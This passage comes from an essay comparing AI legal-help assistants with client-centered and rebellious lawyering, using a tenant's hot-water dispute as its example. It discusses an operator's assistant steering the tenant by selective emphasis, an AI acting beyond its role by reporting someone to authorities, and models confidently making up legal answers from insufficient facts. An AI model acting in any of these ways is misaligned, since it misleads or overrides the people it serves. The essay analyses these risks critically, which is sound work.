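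OpenAI also forbids its models from steering users toward the models' own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or by "selective emphasis." But the landlord's assistant steers Denise toward the landlord's agenda rather than its own, and the Acme example shows that OpenAI lets operators influence what a model brings up.

Operators face limits too, since OpenAI doesn't allow anyone to use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Whether offering a payment plan without mentioning the hot water counts as manipulation is debatable, because businesses ordinarily behave this way.

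OpenAI also promises that people using its own products, such as ChatGPT, will be able to see the important rules behind a model's behavior. It encourages operators to do the same but doesn't require it, because this "may not make sense in all cases." It adds that anyone can get a transparent service by using OpenAI's own products. Denise could therefore take her question to ChatGPT, but only if the landlord's assistant had given her a reason to look elsewhere.

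To avoid paternalism, OpenAI makes as many of its rules as possible into defaults that users can change by asking. This protects people who know what they want, but it does less for people who don't know what they could ask for, because they only ever see the default. Dinerstein had the same worry about lawyers who list the options first.

Parts of the rules also resemble Wexler's advice to lawyers. OpenAI wants assistants to help users build tools for dealing with the world themselves, not to make decisions for them. A model may suggest how to approach a difficult colleague but must never contact him on its own initiative. It must not enforce the law either, so it couldn't report Denise's landlord to the housing inspector just because it thought she should. These rules stop an assistant from taking over by acting, but a regnant assistant could still take over by telling Denise what to do.

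OpenAI has a weaker counterpart to the rebellious idea that clients should help make the rules. It lets any employee propose changes to the document and collects feedback from the public. But probably few tenants in Denise's position know the document exists and have time to comment on it. A legal aid organization that runs an assistant could go further by asking a group of tenants to review the assistant's instructions, much as federally funded offices once had to put community members on their boards.

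Kieslich and colleagues offer some support for this idea. They asked 488 people, representative of the German population, about using AI for legal advice and for settling disputes. The respondents identified a wide range of risks and benefits and weighed them against each other in complex ways. European law doesn't require anyone to consult people like them, and it leaves most risk assessments to companies.

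Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have defended users' autonomy for reasons that client-centered lawyers would recognize. Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their own values, and that an assistant that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's may disempower the user, even when the intentions are good. They compare their view with the psychotherapy of Carl Rogers, whose work also influenced client-centered counseling. Their argument comes from a research paper and does not bind Anthropic or the operators who use Claude.

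Published rules don't guarantee how a model behaves either. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its rules. It has also revised the rules since October 2025. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18, and in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits.

### Where the analogy breaks down

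The Model Rules require a lawyer to follow her client's decision about whether to settle, and the authorities can discipline a lawyer who doesn't. Denise has no such protection with an AI assistant. If it talks like a client-centered lawyer, she may wrongly assume that it owes her loyalty and will keep her secrets. An assistant that asks what matters most to her should therefore make clear that it isn't her lawyer, especially when her landlord may be able to read her answer.

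An assistant also has less control over Denise's case than a lawyer would. Like the clients of the Salt Lake City clinic with their court papers, she reads the letter, changes it if she likes and decides whether to send it. The assistant would have more control if she let it send messages and accept offers for her. OpenAI wants a model with such powers to agree with the user in advance on what it may do and when it must stop and ask, much as a considerate lawyer would with a client who told him to handle everything.

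It is also unclear who would be dominating Denise, since the landlord's assistant is carrying out the landlord's choices. Comparing the operator to a legal aid office may be more useful than comparing the assistant to a lawyer, because the office decides which cases to take, what its lawyers may offer, and which funders to please. If that comparison holds, training AI assistants to have good manners will achieve little unless someone also limits what operators can tell them to do.

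The analogy to rebellious lawyering is weaker than the analogy to client-centered lawyering. López and his fellow student learned about their clients by knocking on their doors. An assistant can't do that, sit through a tenants' meeting, or introduce Denise to her neighbors. Ten people in her building might ask the same assistant about the hot water on the same night, and none of them would find out about the others, whereas a lawyer with all ten files would see the connection.

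An operator could connect tenants who have the same problem by searching their conversations, but that would expose people who thought they were asking in private. A landlord could also use the same search to find out who was complaining. A tenants' group that ran its own assistant could instead ask each tenant whether she would like to hear from neighbors with the same problem, though someone from the group would still have to call a meeting.

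The most serious danger is that an assistant may defer to a wrong account. Denise's hot water may be off because her lease makes her responsible for the gas bill and she hasn't paid it. A lawyer who read the lease would discover this, but an assistant has only her version. Lou and Shin think the most worrying and probably most likely outcome is that a model will accept a user's mistaken legal premise and build on it. They cite research by Joren and colleagues, who found that leading models often made up an answer when they had too little information, and became more confident when given more information that was still not enough. So if Denise added three paragraphs about her landlord's rudeness, she might get a more confident reply that was no more accurate.

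Client-centered counseling never required lawyers to take the client's word for everything. Binder and Price's lawyer gave only brief advice until he had checked the law and the facts. An assistant that gives its advice in the first reply hasn't had the chance to check them, so it should tell Denise what the advice depends on. The client-centered reply above didn't do this. It told her that a judge might take $600 off her debt, but it didn't ask who was responsible for the hot water. It should have asked her to look in her lease first.
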